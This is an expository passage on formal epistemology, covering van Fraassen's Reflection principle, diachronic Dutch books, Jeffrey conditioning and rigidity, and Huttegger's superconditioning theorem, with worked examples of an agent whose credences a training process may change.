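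An agent whose credences average out correctly is therefore safe from the first kind of book, but it needs Reflection to be safe from the second as well. The second book is the Lewis–Teller book with "my later credence is 0.7" in place of "the report is good". The guaranteed loss is again the gap between two prices (here 0.4) multiplied by the agent's present credence that its later credence will be 0.7.

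Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is good. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) reports that some find Reflection so implausible that they conclude something must be wrong with Dutch books over time in general. By 1995 van Fraassen himself no longer wanted to rely on bets, because he thought they brought in a theory of decision that might be too simple. He kept them as a heuristic but based his argument on the example of a weather forecaster instead.

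A forecaster announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the 6 p.m. news and updates the figure for the 8 a.m. news, using a manual he wrote himself. Someone works through the manual and finds that every possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20 percent. No conscientious forecaster could ignore this finding. A listener who has to decide tonight whether to take an umbrella tomorrow would like the evening forecast to be the best available guide to the morning one, and this forecast is certain to be too high.

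The example is convincing, but it depends on the forecaster having written the manual. Suppose he learns instead that a prankster will break into the studio overnight and replace his script with one that says 90 percent. He now knows that the morning figure will be higher than his evening forecast, but this gives him no reason to change that forecast. Fixed training is much more like the prank than like a badly written manual.

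### Pills, drink, sirens and dinner

Most of the critics' examples have the same structure as the prankster case. If someone is certain that they will take Christensen's drug LSQ, and that it will make them 99 percent confident that they can fly, Reflection requires them to be 99 percent confident that they can fly before they take the drug. Christensen commented that satisfying the principle in some cases would be "downright stupid".

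In Patrick Maher's central example, someone is sure that after ten drinks they will be confident they can drive home safely. While sober, they don't think this confidence would be any evidence that they could. Similarly, Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but expects that while he hears the sirens he will believe it leads to happiness.

In William Talbott's example, unlike these, nothing goes wrong. A man who has just eaten spaghetti is sure that he had it for dinner tonight. He also knows that in a year he will have forgotten this evening, and that if someone asks him about the date, he will go by how often he eats spaghetti, perhaps one night in ten. If he followed Reflection, he would now doubt that he had spaghetti tonight, even though he has just eaten it.

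Slanted training is a harder case than any of these, because the later credence is evidence about X. The agent will be at 0.9 only if the report was good, so its credence in X given a later credence of 0.9 should be 0.7, the same as its credence given a good report. By the same reasoning, its credence in X given a later credence of 0.4 should be 0.1. Reflection instead requires 0.9 and 0.4. If the agent obeyed Reflection in both cases and kept its credences in the two reports, its present credence in X would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.57 just because it had learned something about its trainers.

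A later credence of 0.9 is thus strong evidence for X, but it doesn't justify a credence of 0.9 in X. The agent should adjust it downward, as one would adjust the temperature shown by a thermometer that reads two degrees high.

Van Fraassen has an argument that might seem to block this. It is a theorem of probability that someone's present credence in X must equal a weighted average of their credences in X given each of their possible future opinions, whatever they think of those opinions. He sees three ways to comply. The first is Reflection. The second is to treat one's future opinions as irrelevant to the facts, though then it is hard to see the point of forming them. The third is to give them some value as opinions and arrange the numbers so that they average out, which he thinks would be laborious.

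But slanted training is an example of the last option, and the agent doesn't have to arrange anything. The numbers average out to 0.3 because the agent has coherent credences about X, the report and the effect of the training on it. Random training is an example of the second option. In that case van Fraassen is right that the agent would see no point in its future opinion, but no one will ask the agent whether it wants to form that opinion.

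### In control or out of it

Van Fraassen responds to the Ulysses case without amending Reflection. He argues that every supposed counterexample faces a dilemma, which depends on whether the person will still be in charge of their opinions.

Van Fraassen imagines a scientist whose team has established that a dietary deficiency causes belief in philosophical materialism. She is not a materialist, but she has learned that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. He thinks that if she is asked whether she will become a materialist, she should say that, since she has been warned, she will take good care to change her mind only for good reasons. In the same way, someone in charge of the department's cookie fund, when asked whether they are going to steal from it, says no without looking up the rate of theft among people in their position.

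This need not be wishful thinking. People with chilblains can learn to predict rain from the pain, and if their chilblains get worse, they start to require more pain before they predict rain. They still feel inclined to predict rain at the old level of pain, but they don't treat that inclination as their considered opinion. The scientist might handle a growing sympathy for materialism in the same way.

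If the deficiency is so strong that she can't do this, the other horn applies. What she says in five years will be no more her opinion than if she were talking in her sleep or repeating a hypnotist's suggestion. Reflection is about a person's genuine future opinions, and she won't have any, just as she won't if she is dead, so she doesn't violate it.

The dilemma handles the extreme cases well, but many ordinary cases fall between them, and van Fraassen admits a slippery slope. He calls Maher's drinker an unrealistic fiction, because nobody is completely sure what drink will do to them, and it sometimes makes people less confident. This reply seems weak, because people can violate Reflection without being completely sure. They violate it if their credence in driving safely, given that they will later be confident of it, is lower than that later confidence. Most sensible people meet this condition.

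An agent that expects slanted training is also in the middle. It can't control the process, so resolving to change its mind only for good reasons would have no effect. But after training it will reason from its credence of 0.9, bet on it and defend it in argument, which is usually all that having an opinion involves. If it could recalibrate like the chilblain sufferers, it would treat its pull towards 0.9 as a sign of a good report and settle on 0.7, and there would be no violation. But the example rules this out by supposing that training fixes its credence at 0.9.

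Maher raised a further difficulty by imagining a drug that makes people unaccountably sure which horse will win a race. Someone who satisfies Reflection must now be sure that whichever horse they come to favour will win, so they should be eager to take the drug and bet. Van Fraassen answers that anyone who already thinks the drug is likely to make their opinions less reliable is committed not to use it. That is surely right about the drug, but a person who believes that they will be sure of a horse, and that their being sure won't make it a likely winner, violates Reflection, unless the drugged certainty doesn't count as an opinion. A commitment not to take the drug also doesn't help someone who will be given it anyway.

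Van Fraassen suggests that the man in Talbott's forgotten dinner example should have a vague opinion in a year. The man should have a definite view about how often he was eating spaghetti at the time, but no view about the particular evening. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so today's near-certainty falls inside it. Van Fraassen concedes in a note that this doesn't work if today's credence is exactly 1 and there is some chance that it will later be definitely lower. The recommendation also seems strange, because a man who knows that he ate spaghetti one night in ten, and knows nothing else about the evening, has as good a reason for a credence of 0.1 as anyone ever has.

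### Restricting the principle to learning

Most people who favor Reflection restrict it. Jeffrey proposed in 1988 that it should cover only changes of mind that the person regards as reasonable. The same idea appears in less formal discussions, such as the LessWrong post *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, which compares a good reasoner to a deep stock market. If traders can foresee what everyone will believe about a company tomorrow, they trade on it today and the price moves. Likewise, someone who can foresee what they will conclude at the end of a course of study should conclude it now.

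The first comment objects that if you know you are about to be forced into a brainwashing machine and will come out believing that the moon is made of green cheese, then by this rule you should believe it now. The commenter also gives the example of a long new password that you expect to forget by next week, which, like Talbott's dinner example, involves forgetting. Another commenter replies that the post limited its claim to credences you reach by your own reasoning. The rule therefore covers a machine that persuades you with evidence, but not one that simply overwrites your brain.

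Some of the other comments point out that "unpredictable" is too strong, since a person who expects no new evidence can be confident that their credence of 0.5 will still be 0.5 next year. An ideal Bayesian can't foresee a change in one direction on average. Even this needs a qualification about survival, because someone with a tumour that may kill them within a year can expect that, if they are still alive then, they will be more confident than today that it was harmless. (The 1984 form of Reflection copes with this case, because it only concerns what to believe given that one will have a certain credence.) There is also a danger of circularity, since a person who predicts that they will move to 93 percent, and moves there because they predicted it, has followed the rule but could have done so with any other number.

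Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, states the restriction most carefully. He claims that an agent can't violate Reflection while thinking that it will form its later credences in an epistemically rational way, but he denies that Reflection is a requirement on every rational change of belief. Ulysses violates Reflection, and he expects his beliefs to be irrational once he hears the song, so his case fits Huttegger's claim. This doesn't mean that he should change what he believes now. Huttegger kept this focus on learning in his book *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017).

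He also points out that "foreseen credences" can mean either planned credences or predicted ones. An agent that faces slanted training but plans to conditionalize satisfies Reflection for its planned credences and violates it for its predicted ones. The dispute between van Fraassen and the defenders of planning looks smaller once one distinguishes the two senses.

Huttegger supports the principle with an argument from accuracy. It applies even if the agent can't describe the coming evidence in advance, or will only think about X for a while. For each credence it might end up with, the agent can ask how likely X is, given that it ends up with that credence. If the answer differs from the credence, the agent expects the answer to be more accurate. With random training, the answer is 0.3 for both possible later credences. By its present credences, the agent expects a Brier score of 0.21 if it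 stays at 0.3, and 0.29 if it adopts whichever credence the training gives it. A change satisfies Reflection only if the agent can't expect to improve on its later credences in this way.

So the gap between a later credence in X and the agent's present probability for X given that credence measures how far the agent distrusts the process. The restricted principle is hard to dispute, partly because it no longer gives an agent much guidance. The agent must already have decided whether its training is a way of learning about X before it can use the principle to decide whether to defer to the result.

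Huttegger treats forgetting as a mild form of epistemic irrationality, which it may be reasonable to tolerate because remembering every dinner would take more effort than it is worth. Calling someone irrational for not recalling what he ate a year ago sounds harsh. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, handles the case better. He understands Reflection as complete deference to one's future self, and holds that one should believe what one expects that self would believe if it also had the evidence that only one's present self has. Next year's self, if reminded of tonight's dinner, would be sure it was spaghetti, so tonight's self can be sure too. The amendment only addresses lost information, so it doesn't help with Ulysses, who won't have forgotten any facts about the rocks.

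Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, in *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), set the betting argument aside and ask what the Reflection principle means. They argue that, properly interpreted, it is less counterintuitive than it looks, and that examples like Christensen's leave its status open. They also argue that it makes sense without voluntarism. Someone who thinks that stating a credence is just describing oneself can accept Reflection too, and may even find it easier to explain. If so, an agent could be bound by the principle without having promised anything.

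### Does conditionalization imply Reflection?

Van Fraassen thought his critics had missed that anyone who accepts conditionalization is already committed to Reflection. An ideal conditionalizer's future credence in a claim will be its present credence conditional on what it learns, and its present credence is a weighted average of the credences it might end up with. He found it remarkable that philosophers who had been comfortable with conditionalization for years were so shocked by Reflection. He offered Reflection as a partial answer to what rationality requires of people who don't always conditionalize.

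Jonathan Weisberg, in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* (2007), argued that neither conditionalization nor Reflection implies the other. Suppose an agent is about to go through informative training but wrongly believes that the training will be slanted. It reads a good report, conditionalizes correctly and arrives at a credence of 0.7 in X. It still violated Reflection beforehand, because its credence in X given a later credence of 0.9 was 0.7. Conversely, an agent that expects informative training can satisfy Reflection today even if a bump on the head tomorrow changes its credences arbitrarily, because Reflection concerns only what it believes today.

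To derive Reflection from conditionalization, one has to assume the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and that what it conditionalizes on will be true. Reflection then follows because the agent will have credence 0.7 in X only if the report is good, and its credence in X given a good report is 0.7.

The second condition is easy to overlook but makes a noticeable difference. Suppose the agent is sure that it will conditionalize on whatever report it thinks it has read, but expects to mistake one bad report in ten for a good one, whether or not X is true. Out of thirty cases, it will end up with a credence of 0.7 in X in twelve, the ten with good reports and two of the twenty with bad ones. X is true in seven of the ten and, on average, in 0.2 of the two. So its present credence in X, given that its future credence will be 0.7, should be 7.2 divided by 12, or 0.6. No drug or siren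 affects this agent, and it updates perfectly on what it takes its evidence to be, but it still shouldn't defer entirely to its future self. Few real agents can rule out mistakes of this kind.

Reflection is more closely connected to whether a change of credence can be represented as conditionalization than to what the agent becomes certain of. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalization, possibly on propositions the agent lacks, exactly when the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of Reflection. An agent's credences can therefore change in a way that satisfies this form of Reflection without the agent ever becoming certain of anything it could put into words.

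## The view that credences may change without a proposition learned

Richard Jeffrey thought that many good changes of mind happen without the agent becoming certain of anything, a position he called radical probabilism. Bradley's *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* describes it as denying two classical Bayesian ideas. One is that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. The other is that an agent may justifiably change its beliefs only by learning something with certainty.

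The view matters for an agent facing training because training might adjust its credences without making it certain of any proposition, which would leave it nothing to conditionalize on. A radical probabilist doesn't conclude from this that the change is irrational, but still needs a way to distinguish a reasonable change from the effects of LSQ.

### A cloth by candlelight

In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Their credence that it is green rises from 0.3 to 0.7, while their credence that it is blue falls from 0.3 to 0.25 and that it is violet from 0.4 to 0.05. The person hasn't learned that the cloth is green. A classical Bayesian will say they have learned how the cloth looked and should conditionalize on that.

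Jeffrey doubted that people have a proposition for exactly how a cloth looks by candlelight. That look is hard to put into words, and few people have a prior credence that a blue cloth would look exactly that way. According to *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026), Jeffrey thought the best we can do is describe the effect on the observer by listing the new credences.

Frank Ramsey had already noticed the same problem with uncertain memories. In Yablo's version, someone sort of remembers falling off a horse on their fifth birthday, but they may be remembering only their fear of falling when the horse kicked. They certainly fell if the memory is of a fall, and there is a 0.2 chance they fell if it is of the fear. As the memory becomes clearer, their credence that it is of a fall goes from 0.55 to 0.99, so their credence that they fell should go from 0.64 to about 0.99. Someone who waited for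 certainty before updating would stay at their old credence of 0.1 until they were certain the memory was of a fall, then jump to 1.

Jeffrey's rule handles these cases by averaging. Let E be the proposition that a cloth is green, and X the proposition that it came from a particular workshop. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in E, and its credence in X is 0.6 given E and 0.1 given not-E. Its overall credence in X is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3. A glimpse of the cloth then changes the agent's credence in E.

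| New credence in E | Calculation | New credence in X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 | 0.6 |

The last row is ordinary conditionalization, which is therefore a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

### When the rule is right

The calculation still uses the old conditional credences, 0.6 and 0.1, after the glimpse. The rule is correct only if these should stay the same, a condition called rigidity. They should stay the same if whatever changed the agent's credences bears on X only through E. If the glimpse gave the agent information only about the colour, the agent has no reason to change its view of where green cloth comes from.

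A glimpse could break this condition. Suppose the agent also notices an unusual weave that the workshop is known for. Its credence in X given that the cloth is green should then rise above 0.6, and a credence of 0.5 in X would be too low. The agent could fix this with a finer partition that covers the weave as well as the colour.

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, give an example in which the right partition is clear. An agent considers three trials, each of which may succeed or fail. At first it regards the order of successes and failures as irrelevant, so it treats any two sequences with the same number of successes as equally likely. A colleague then reports something relevant to the success rate but not to the order. The agent can't express the report as an event among the eight possible sequences, but it can reassess the probabilities of zero, one, two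 and three successes. Since the order is still irrelevant, its credences in the sequences given each number of successes should stay the same, and Jeffrey's rule then determines its new credence in each sequence.

Suppose the new credences in zero, one, two and three successes are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first trial succeeds in a third of the sequences with one success, two thirds of those with two, and the only sequence with three. The agent's new credence that the first trial will succeed is therefore 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.4, or about 0.67.

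Diaconis and Zabell connect rigidity with the standard statistical idea of sufficiency. A summary of some data is sufficient for a set of probability distributions if, once we know the summary, the remaining details don't help us tell which distribution the data came from. Here the distributions are the agent's old and new credences. The number of successes is sufficient because both sets of credences treat the order in the same way. In the cloth example, the colour is sufficient if the two sets agree about everything else once the colour is known.

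Rigidity always holds for some partition. If each member of the partition is a single possibility, the credences conditional on each member cannot change. Jeffrey's rule then fits any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero, including the effects of a drug, but it gives no guidance, because the agent must supply every new credence itself. The rule is useful only when the agent can find a coarse partition that captures all the information the experience gave it.

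Bradley goes further and argues that conditional credences can change directly, even when the agent has learned no fact that explains the change. Someone might decide that green cloth is better evidence for the workshop than they had thought, while their credence that this cloth is green stays the same. Rigidity can also fail because a change in one belief gives the agent grounds for changing a conditional one. Bradley concludes that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule are tools in what Jeffrey called the "art of judgment", not valid rules of inference.

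### Bets against a non-rigid agent

Brad Armendt extended the Lewis–Teller argument to Jeffrey's rule, also called probability kinematics, in *Is There a Dutch Book Theorem for Probability Kinematics?* (1980). The cloth example shows how such a Dutch book can work. Suppose the agent's credence in E will move to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the glimpse. Either way, its credence in X given E will rise from 0.6 to 0.9, although it doesn't think the glimpse will tell it anything about X beyond the colour.

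The bookmaker uses a ticket that pays $1 if X is true and is void if the cloth isn't green. Before the glimpse, the agent sells this ticket for $0.60 and pays $0.12 for a side bet that pays $0.30 if the cloth is green. After the glimpse, the agent buys the ticket back for $0.90.

| Bet | Green, X true | Green, X false | Not green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the conditional ticket at 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
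| Buys the side bet at 0.12 | +0.18 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Buys the conditional ticket at 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Total | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to know how the glimpse will change the agent's credence in E, because the prices of the conditional tickets don't depend on that credence. The loss again equals the difference between the two prices, multiplied by the agent's initial credence in E.

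Suppose the conditional credence will rise only after certain glimpses. The bookmaker can make the earlier bets void unless one of those glimpses happens, but the fair price of the earlier ticket is then the agent's credence in X given E and a glimpse of that kind. If the agent thinks the glimpse bears on X only through the colour, this price is still $0.60 and the agent loses. If the agent expects to see the weave in such a glimpse, the price may already be $0.90, and the bookmaker gains nothing. The bets therefore support rigidity only in cases where it was already plausible.

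Brian Skyrms reached a similar conclusion in *Dynamic Coherence and Probability Kinematics* (1987). He argued that, as far as coherence goes, changing one's credences by Jeffrey's rule on an appropriate partition has the same status as conditionalizing on an appropriate proposition. If the Lewis–Teller Dutch book is a good argument for planning to conditionalize, there is an equally good one for planning to follow Jeffrey's rule when the coming experience will be uncertain.

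These books also work only if the change in the agent's credences is predictable. If nobody can predict whether the conditional credence will rise or fall, a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can't tell whether to start by buying the ticket or by selling it. Radical probabilists can therefore allow someone to think hard about the workshop and come out with different conditional credences, provided the person couldn't have predicted the direction of the change. An agent that knows in detail what training will do to it has much less of this freedom.

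### The order of experiences

Under Jeffrey's rule, an agent's final credence can depend on the order of its experiences. If one glimpse moves its credence in E to 0.8 and a second moves it to 0.2, the agent ends at 0.2. If the glimpses come in the other order, it ends at 0.8. This seems wrong at first, since the same two experiences shouldn't support different conclusions when only their order differs.

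In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces the solution to Rudolf Carnap, who corresponded with Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Carnap pointed out that a new credence reflects both the new experience and everything the agent already knew. Two glimpses that leave the agent with a credence of 0.2 in green can therefore provide different evidence. A glimpse that lowers the credence from 0.4 is fairly weak evidence against green, while one that lowers it from 0.8 is very strong evidence.

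Hartry Field's repair (1978) is to measure an experience by the strength of its input and not by the credence at which the agent ends up. One measure of strength is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. A credence of 0.4 in E means odds of 2 to 3, and a credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so a glimpse that moves the agent from 0.4 to 0.8 has a Bayes factor of 6. One that would move it from 0.4 to 0.2 has a factor of 3/8. If the agent has both glimpses, it multiplies its initial odds by both factors and gets odds of 3 to 2, whatever the order. Its credence in E is then 0.6 and its credence in X is 0.4. (Field's own formula takes geometric means of such factors, which gives the same result here.)

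Jeffrey hoped to use a simpler measure, the ratio of the new credence to the old one. But as Wagner explains, this ratio doesn't carry over from one prior to another. If a glimpse takes the agent from 0.4 to 0.8, the ratio is 2, and applying it to an agent that started at 0.7 would give a credence of 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1. Jeffrey noticed the problem and found a remedy, but never discussed it in print.

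Daniel Garber objected to Field's proposal in 1980. If a glimpse always has the same strength, then looking repeatedly at a cloth under the same candle would drive the agent towards certainty that it is green, but nobody should become certain of that just by staring at it in bad light. With a factor of 6, the agent's credence in E would go from 0.4 to 0.8, 0.96 and then 0.993.

Wagner responds by treating the number as a measure of what the agent learned from the experience, rather than as the effect of a physical stimulus, as Field did. The agent learns very little from a second look under the same candle, so the second factor should be close to 1. This seems right, but it means the agent has to judge how much of each experience is new. Someone who becomes more confident every time they hear the same slogan is counting one piece of evidence many times.

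### What conditionalization could have produced

Jeffrey's rule assumes that the agent can identify a partition whose credences the experience directly changed. Often it can't, and only the credences before and after are known. Huttegger follows Skyrms in calling such cases black-box learning. His test is whether a better-informed agent, with propositions the real agent lacks, could have reached the same credences by conditionalizing on those propositions. If so, something could in principle have been learned. Representing a change of credence in this way is called superconditioning.

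The theorem covers an agent that will end up with one of several posteriors. Such a representation exists exactly when the general form of Reflection mentioned earlier holds, which for finitely many possibilities means that the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, and the same weights have to work for every possibility. With P for the prior, P₁ to Pₙ for the posteriors and B₁ to Bₙ for the weights, the condition is

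P(ω) = B₁P₁(ω) + … + BₙPₙ(ω) for every possibility ω.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that conditionalizing on the members of a partition of some larger space produces the posteriors. The prior probability of any possibility is then the average of its probabilities given each member, weighted by the members' probabilities. So the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors.

For the other direction, suppose the weights exist. We can then build the larger space by making one copy of each possibility for each posterior and tagging the copy with that posterior's index. The copy of ω with tag i gets probability Bᵢ × Pᵢ(ω). The probabilities of a possibility's copies add up to its prior probability. If we conditionalize on tag i, the weight Bᵢ cancels and we get the posterior Pᵢ.

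For informative training, the posteriors in X are 0.7 and 0.1, and the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The construction gives the following probabilities.

| | Tag 1 | Tag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X true | 7/30 | 2/30 |
| X false | 3/30 | 18/30 |

These are the thirty cases the running example started with, with tags in place of the good and bad reports. The credences alone were enough to reconstruct the evidence, or at least something with the same structure.

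Fixed and slanted training fail the test because the prior, 0.3, lies outside the range of their posteriors. No proposition in any larger space could take a conditionalizer from 0.3 to 0.9 in some cases and to 0.4 in the rest. Huttegger takes such a failure to indicate, at least as a first approximation, that no learning event supports the shift and that the shift is epistemically irrational. In the slanted case, this applies to the shift as a whole. The agent does receive a real report, but it can't have reached its final credences by learning.

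### Why passing is not enough

Random training passes because it has the same posteriors as informative training and so produces the same table. In that table, X is true in seven tenths of the cases with the first tag and one tenth of those with the second, so the tags carry information about X. But the tags exist only in the mathematics, and the real lottery carries no information about X.

This result depends on which propositions we include. The table includes only X, its negation and the tags. Suppose we also include the lottery's outcome, which the agent will know after training. Its prior credence that X is true and that the lottery will leave its credence in X at 0.7 is a third of 0.3, or 0.1. After training, its credence in this conjunction will be either 0.7 or 0. Since it will be certain of the outcome, the posterior of 0.7 must have weight 1/3, which makes the average about 0.23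 rather than 0.1. The prior is no longer an average of the posteriors, so random training fails.

So an agent that will know which way the lottery went can use Huttegger's test to detect random training, but an agent that will notice only a new confidence in X, and has no opinion about where it came from, can't detect it this way. Huttegger proves more generally that if the agent would be certain of its posterior credences, whatever they turned out to be, his condition implies the stricter principle of Reflection, which random training violates.

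The weights in the theorem also don't have to match the agent's actual chances of ending up with each posterior. Suppose the agent's present credence in X is 0.3, and training leaves it at 0.7 nine times in ten and at 0.1 otherwise. The agent should then expect its later credence to average 0.64, more than double its present one. If the model includes only X, this training still meets the theorem's condition, since some weighted average of 0.7 and 0.1 is 0.3. An agent that knows the chances should apply the averaging condition from the previous section as well.

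In a stranger example from Huttegger, an agent will end up with one of two posteriors, each of which assigns probability 0.9 to the agent having the other. The agent will therefore be confidently wrong about which one it has. Yet the change passes the test as long as the prior is an average of the two posteriors. Huttegger concludes that having a superconditioning model is at best a necessary condition for rational learning.

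Passing the test may not even be necessary, because the test assumes that the evidence forms a partition. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and a host who knows where it is will open an empty door, either the left or the right. If the agent conditionalizes only on "the prize isn't behind that door", its credence in the middle door will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever door the host opens. This change fails the test, although the agent will have conditionalized on a truth. "Not behind the left door" and "not behind the right door" don't form a partition, because both can be true. If the agent instead conditionalizes on which door the host opened, and thinks he would choose at random if both were empty, its credence in the middle door stays at 1/3.

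Some philosophers think that evidence often overlaps in this way, especially when agents can't tell exactly what their evidence is. Huttegger doesn't claim to have a decisive answer, but he points out that agents who conditionalize on overlapping propositions can be vulnerable to Dutch books and don't always maximize expected accuracy, which suggests that these are not genuine cases of learning. The door example supports him, because the agent in it makes an obvious mistake and the test detects it.

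### A single change of credence

An older, related theorem by Diaconis and Zabell has a condition that is much easier to satisfy. One can represent a single shift, from one prior to one posterior, as conditionalization exactly when there is a number B such that no possibility's new probability is more than B times its old one. With finitely many possibilities, this rules out only changes that give positive probability to something that had probability zero.

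Fixed training passes this weaker test easily. For example, an agent could move from 0.3 to exactly 0.9 by conditionalizing on a message that is certain to arrive if X is true and has a 1/21 chance of arriving if X is false. LSQ also passes, as long as the person had some credence, however small, that they could fly.

The message would arrive with probability 1/3, and if it didn't arrive, the agent's credence in X would fall to zero. The average of 0.9 and 0, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.3. In fixed training, the second outcome never happens. An agent that considers only its final credence can always find a possible message that would have justified it. It has to ask what other credences the process might have produced, and what would have determined which one it ended up with.

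For nearly every credence, an agent could have learned something that made that credence reasonable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to defend a change of mind after the fact. It is also a reason for an agent to write down its forecast before training, since the forecast lists the other credences it might have ended up with.

### A rule for fallible agents

David Lewis said that he and Jeffrey were considering different cases. His advice to conditionalize was for "a severely idealized, superhuman subject" who runs no risk of mistaking the evidence, while Jeffrey's was for fallible people who can't follow Lewis's advice. On this account, an agent that needs Jeffrey's rule is limited in some way.

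Huttegger replies that the difference is smaller than it looks. If a Jeffrey shift passes his test, the agent has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalizing on propositions in a richer language. Skyrms described an automaton with this structure. Its engineer sees its probabilities change without any statement becoming certain, but it may be conditionalizing in a machine language that the engineer can't read. Something similar may be true of people whose visual systems process a scene without giving them words for it.

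This reply helps only with shifts that pass, since the others have no counterpart. It also doesn't show that the counterpart's evidence is real, as random training demonstrated. But it does answer the objection that an agent is irrational merely because it can't say what it learned. Most people can't say what makes a face familiar, and it would be odd to conclude that they shouldn't trust their recognition of it.

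### Finding out that the input was corrupt

Jonathan Weisberg raised a more difficult problem in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009). Suppose the agent sees the cloth under a lamp, and its credence in green rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Later it learns that the lamp was tinted and would have made any cloth look green. Its credence should return to 0.4, but rigidity prevents this.

Before the glimpse, the agent had credence 0.1 that the lamp was tinted, and it thought the tint had nothing to do with the cloth's colour. So its credence in a tinted lamp was 0.1 given green and 0.1 given not green. Rigidity keeps both conditional credences the same through the glimpse. The tint therefore remains irrelevant to the colour, and when the agent learns that the lamp was tinted and conditionalizes, its credence in green stays at 0.8.

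Weisberg presents the problem as a dilemma between two attractive ideas. One is that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. The other, called holism, is that what an experience supports always depends on one's background beliefs. He argues that neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can satisfy both. Field's repair makes the order irrelevant by giving each glimpse a fixed strength, but that strength should depend on what the agent believes about the lamp.

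One reply uses a finer partition that includes the state of the lamp. For simplicity, we assume that the agent's credence that the lamp is tinted stays at 0.1 after the glimpse.

| Possibility | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| Green, lamp tinted | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Not green, lamp tinted | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Green, lamp normal | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Not green, lamp normal | 0.54 | 0.14 |

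The agent's credence in green is again 0.8 after the glimpse. But if it then learns that the lamp was tinted, only the first two rows remain, and its credence in green returns to 0.4.

This works only if the agent thought of the tinted lamp when it looked at the cloth, and of anything else that might later turn out to have been wrong. Jeffrey's rule also doesn't specify how to divide the new credence among the four rows. The agent must already know that a glimpse under a tinted lamp is worthless, which is most of what we wanted a theory of evidence to explain.

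An agent that foresees its training can include "training moved me" in its partition from the beginning, which puts it in a better position than someone who never suspected the lamp. Someone who finds out only afterwards that a pill caused their confidence did not have that possibility in their partition. If they keep their new conditional credences fixed, the discovery may leave their confidence unchanged.

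### What the experience may have shown

Yablo thinks rigidity is the wrong requirement even when the agent becomes certain of something. In his example, Al and Betty each toss a fair coin, and an observer becomes certain that at least one coin landed heads. This can be true in three equally likely ways, so conditionalizing on it gives a credence of 1/3 that both landed heads.

Whether 1/3 is right depends on how the observer learned that at least one coin landed heads. If someone who can see both coins holds up a sign saying so, 1/3 is correct. But suppose the observer sees the left-hand coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air. The chance that both will land heads is then 1/2. Or suppose the observer twice glimpses a coin showing heads and can't tell whether it was the same coin both times. If they think it is as likely as not that they saw both coins,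 their credence that both landed heads should be 3/4.

Yablo therefore proposes a rule that he calls active conditioning. The observer considers the things that the experience may have shown them, and how likely each is. Their new credence in a hypothesis is the average of their old credences in it given each of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each possibility now is. When the left-hand coin lands heads, the observer has seen either Al's coin or Betty's land heads, each with probability 1/2. Given either one, the other coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the average is 1/2.

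A classical Bayesian would answer that the observer learned more than that at least one coin landed heads, and should conditionalize on everything they learned. Yablo grants that this answer is not definitively wrong, but he thinks the required propositions would be bafflingly complex, and that we often believe they exist only because we know what answer we want.

The classical answer seems better for the single coin. The observer is certain of a simple proposition, "The left-hand coin landed heads", and conditionalizing on it gives 1/2. Yablo's complaint is stronger for the two glimpses, where the observer's credence depends on how similar the coins looked and how much time passed between them. That evidence is hard to state fully, as it was with the cloth.

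Active conditioning also keeps more of Jeffrey's rule than the disagreement about rigidity suggests. It has the same averaging form, but Yablo's partition consists of things the experience might have shown. The credences that stay fixed are therefore conditional on facts about the observer's contact with the coins, rather than on facts about the coins themselves. This is useful for an agent that suspects interference, because the partition can include the possibility that an experience showed it nothing.

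### Evidence without a proposition, and thinking without evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred to write Jeffrey's changes as what he called virtual evidence. The agent treats the glimpse as a signal six times as likely when the cloth is green as when it isn't. It multiplies its odds that the cloth is green by six and adjusts its other credences to match. It doesn't need a proposition that describes the signal or a prior credence that the signal would occur. Two independent pieces of virtual evidence also give the same result in either order, which makes the method convenient for combining the opinions of advisers who can't fully explain their reasons.

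The notation puts little constraint on how credences may change, even though it looks like Bayes's theorem. Fixed training changes the odds on X by a factor of 21, so one can describe it as virtual evidence with a strength of 21. But one calculates that factor from the new credence, not by examining evidence, so writing the change in this form does nothing to justify it.

The better reason to expect credences to change without new evidence is that thinking takes time. This applies even to a well-designed machine that could conditionalize on definite data from its camera. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer program that checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. Someone who knows the program may still be uncertain about its output, and they can reduce this uncertainty by calculating, without observing anything new.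 Standard probability theory does not allow for this, because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth from the beginning.

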